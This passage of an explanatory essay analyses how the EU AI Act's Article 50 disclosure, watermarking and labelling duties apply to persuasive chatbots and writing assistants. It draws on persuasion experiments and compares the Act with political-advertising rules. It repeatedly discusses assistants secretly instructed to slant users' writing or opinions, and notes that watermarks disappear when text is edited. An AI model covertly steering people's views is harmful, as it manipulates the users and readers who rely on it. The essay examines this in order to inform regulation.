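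Ideally, a notice would help people resist bad arguments while still accepting good ones. None of these experiments can show whether that happened, because each chatbot argued in only one way. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that argues for a well-supported claim and others to one that argues for a false or misleading claim, and show the notice to only some of the people in each group. If the notice reduced both chatbots' influence equally, it would have made people more sceptical but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

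## What disclosure laws require and which influence they reach

The notice that halved a chatbot's influence in the British experiment told people what the chatbot had been instructed to do. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a chatbot's provider to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, but not what the chatbot has been instructed to do. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 and also contains rules on marking AI-generated content and labelling some published texts.

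Some of these duties fall on providers, the companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, and others fall on deployers, who use a system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

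| Duty | Who must comply | What people learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): systems that interact with people | Provider | That they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2): generated content | Provider | Nothing, unless they use a detection tool, which shows whether AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
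| Article 50(4): published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | That AI generated or altered the text | 2 August 2026 |

The table leaves out the duties on deepfakes and on systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, because those duties do not concern text.

The later date for marking comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation did not change the other two dates. A chatbot that was on the market before August therefore has until December to start marking its text, but has had to identify itself since August.

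The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the rules on marking and labelling. It includes an optional EU icon in three variants. Companies that do not sign the code must prove compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. The code does not cover the notice a chatbot must give, so providers can design that themselves.

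### What the writer would be told

Suppose the woman replying to a post about social media lives in the EU and is writing in her free time. Her assistant favours social media because its provider instructed it to.

The duty in Article 50(1) covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. The European Commission defines such interaction as a two-way exchange "with a genuine conversational or responsive character." The assistant arguably qualifies, since it reads what she types and responds with text that fits. But the Commission excludes text auto-completion from the duty, along with spam filters and automated translation. If the assistant counts as auto-completion, the provider does not have to tell her anything.

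If the product also has a chat panel, the disclosure duty does cover that panel. The notice would tell the user that she is interacting with an AI system, which she presumably knows. Providers may omit the notice when this is obvious, but the Commission limits the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". It also rules out the exception for systems that children, elderly people or others who might be confused can use. Notifying everyone is a reasonable way to reach the few people who would not recognise a chatbot, though it adds little for the rest.

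The notice must make clear that the user is dealing with something artificial and non-human. One prominent message at the start is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions or chatbots that give financial or health advice, but its examples do not include political persuasion. It also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness," where people stop seeing them. A chatbot instructed to promote one side of a question could fully meet this duty by displaying "You are interacting with an AI system."

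The Act separately prohibits certain practices, including some forms of manipulation, and the Commission points out that a system can comply with Article 50 and still be illegal. But the ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and it would be hard to show that a shift of a few points in someone's opinion of social media meets that standard.

### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) applies to the assistant. Its provider must mark generated text in a way that software can recognise, for instance with a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words) or metadata attached to a file. The article exempts assistive functions for standard editing, but the European Commission reads "standard editing" as preparing existing content for publication, such as by correcting grammar, which excludes generating anything new. An assistant that supplies two whole sentences at a time generates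 new content, so the exemption does not cover it. A text that mixes its sentences with the writer's own still counts as AI-generated.

A tool that suggests only the next word, like the one in Baumler and Daumé's story-writing experiment, would not have to mark its suggestions, even if they all leaned the same way, because single words are too short to be covered. Tools that revise a finished paragraph are harder to classify. Minor polishing is exempt, but changes that affect the meaning, style or intent of a text are not. If AI replaces a few cautious words and makes a writer sound more extreme, the provider may consider that polishing, even though readers get a different idea of what she thinks.

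The mark would probably not survive in the woman's post. She accepts a sentence, deletes a word, types the next two sentences herself and posts everything as plain text, which carries no metadata. A watermark needs a fair amount of unaltered text to be detectable. Providers must make their marks robust against common alterations, but only as far as is technically feasible.

Even if the mark survives, readers will not see it. To detect it, they have to suspect the post and run it through a detection tool, which the provider must make available. Article 50 requires information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content, but for marks the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check. The result shows whether AI generated or altered the text, but not whether the model favoured a side or which one.

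The law requires a mark on the model's output, but writers are influenced by reading that output. In the 2026 co-writing experiments, some people's opinions shifted although they accepted no suggestions. Their essays contained no generated text, so even a perfect watermark would not have revealed the influence on them.

### Labels on published text

Of the three duties, only Article 50(4) could require a visible label on the post. It applies to text that someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets this to include opinions, and the effect of social media on society would surely qualify as a matter of public interest.

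But the woman is not a deployer, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this exclusion covers even someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media. If the platform that hosts her post only distributes what users write, it is not a deployer either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and labels but cannot use Article 50 to make them add new ones.

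The answer changes if she writes for work, and it then depends on what happens before publication.

| Where the co-written text appears | Must it carry a label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On a public forum, as a post she wrote in her free time | No | Personal use |
| In a message to a small, closed group of clients | No | The text is not published |
| In a newspaper, after an editor has examined its substance | No | Human review and editorial responsibility |
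| On a company's website, after a colleague has corrected the spelling | Yes | The check was superficial |
| In the same newspaper, if AI substantially rewrites it after the editor has approved it | Yes | The review came before the AI's changes |

Nobody has to disclose the slant in any of these cases. Where a label is required, it states that AI generated or altered the text. When researchers tested this kind of notice on policy messages, it had little or no effect on persuasion.

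The exception for reviewed text applies only if someone examines the substance of the text and a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and treats fact-checking as the minimum. It also wants readers to be able to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

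Fact-checking is a poor way to detect slant. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed had checked suggestions similarly, and accepted one-sided points because they were true. An editor who looked up every claim in a column about the benefits of social media might find nothing wrong. She could still object that the column is one-sided, but opinion columns usually are, and she couldn't know that the columnist would have written a more balanced one without the assistant.

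It is also unclear whether a writer can review her own article, because the Commission does not explicitly require a second person. A freelance journalist who knows the subject, checks the facts and takes responsibility for the article might avoid the label by approving it herself. If so, the law would rely on the judgement of the person whose views the assistant may already have shifted.

### Naming the sponsor and the purpose

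EU law on political advertising requires disclosure of more than a message's origin. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, political advertisements must be identifiable as such and must name their sponsors. If an advertisement is targeted using personal data, the people who see it must also be told the main criteria and logic used to target them. For example, a voter who sees a video against rent control can find out that a particular landlords' association paid for it and that she was shown it because she is a homeowner over 50.

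The regulation does not cover AI chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying its reasoning to them, so that a persuasive chatbot would have to disclose its goal and instructions as well as the fact that it is an AI. They present this as a supplement to Article 50.

Their own experiment suggests that naming a sponsor would not be enough. Even the control group knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot, and the chatbot's influence fell only when people were also told about its instructions. This was a weak test of sponsorship disclosure, since the campaign had no name and a real sponsor's reputation might make people wary. But a law that copied only the sponsorship rule would leave out the information about instructions, which was the part of the notice that worked in the experiment.

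The European Commission expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, to disclose whom they are acting for as well as the fact that they are AI. An agent that a campaign sends to contact voters would presumably have to name the campaign, but it would not have to reveal its instructions. This requirement goes further than the wording of Article 50(1), which mentions only that people are interacting with an AI system, so a company could challenge it in court.

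Extending the advertising rules to writing assistants would be harder. If a social media company paid for the slant in the woman's assistant, the editor could show her a line such as "Sponsored by a social media company to favour social media." A slant that came from training would have no sponsor to disclose. Neither the advertising regulation nor Article 50 requires a provider to measure such a slant and publish the results.

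Rules outside the EU differ in some of their requirements. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, applies to operators who hide that they are using a bot in order to sell something or influence a vote. The required notice need only disclose that it is a bot, not its purpose. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require the hidden label in a file's metadata to identify the service provider, whereas the EU requires a mark to show only that content is AI-generated or altered. Two US federal bills introduced in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have set rules similar to the EU's, but Stanford HAI notes that neither passed.

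### Reasons that do not depend on persuasion

Disclosure can be worth requiring even if it doesn't make the content less persuasive. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (press release reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, 2026). Likewise, a patient may want to know whether her doctor or a receptionist answered her message, and deceiving her about it would wrong her even if she would follow the advice either way.

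Knowing that they are dealing with a chatbot also lets people decide whether to talk to it at all. Most chatbot experiments cannot measure this benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation, and they note that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave. If an identity notice leads some people to leave, it prevents the chatbot from influencing them, even if it has no effect on those who stay.

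The same argument supports disclosing more than AI involvement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite the philosophical view that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals a purpose. A person may know that she is chatting with an AI without knowing that a campaign has instructed it to change her mind, which is the fact she would be most likely to resent not being told. A right to know whom one is dealing with would seem to cover the campaign as well as the software.

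Marks and labels also help people other than the reader. The European Commission says marking benefits researchers, journalists, regulators and online platforms, among others. Very large platforms have a separate legal duty to assess risks to elections and public debate, and marks could help them find AI-generated content. Researchers could check whether marked posts about fracking favour one side more often than unmarked posts do. That might reveal a lean that no single post would show. However, a difference may also arise because people who choose to write with AI hold different views from those who don't, and the sample would miss lightly edited posts.

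Marks are less useful for identifying who is responsible. The Commission stresses that they show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. This protects anonymous writers but means a mark cannot link a hundred similar posts to the campaign that ordered them. Accountability under Article 50 comes mainly from the rule on editorial responsibility. A reader who finds a false claim in a reviewed article can learn whom to complain to, but not that AI helped write it.

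### Mistaking a label for protection

One objection to labels is that people may mistake them for a safeguard. Article 50 exempts personal use and reviewed text, which cover much of what people write with assistants, so readers who take an unlabelled article for purely human work would often be wrong. Legislators could make a similar mistake by treating AI persuasion as solved once the notices are in place. The Commission's account of Article 50 makes this mistake more likely, since it lists manipulation at scale among the risks that transparency is supposed to reduce.

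Little evidence suggests that a label makes people less careful with the system or text that carries it. In the British experiment, the AI label did not make the chatbot more persuasive. Participants who saw the label rated the chatbot 1.35 points warmer on a 100-point scale (90% confidence interval −0.96 to 3.65). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out a change of more than 5.2 points in either direction.

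Labelling rules are more likely to give readers false reassurance about text that carries no label, and nobody seems to have tested this under the EU's rules. Researchers could give some readers an accurate account of what Article 50 exempts, tell others only that AI-generated text must carry a label, and then ask both groups to judge the same unlabelled article. If the second group trusted the article more, the remedy would be to explain or narrow the exemptions. The labels would still be worth keeping, because readers have a claim to know what they are reading.
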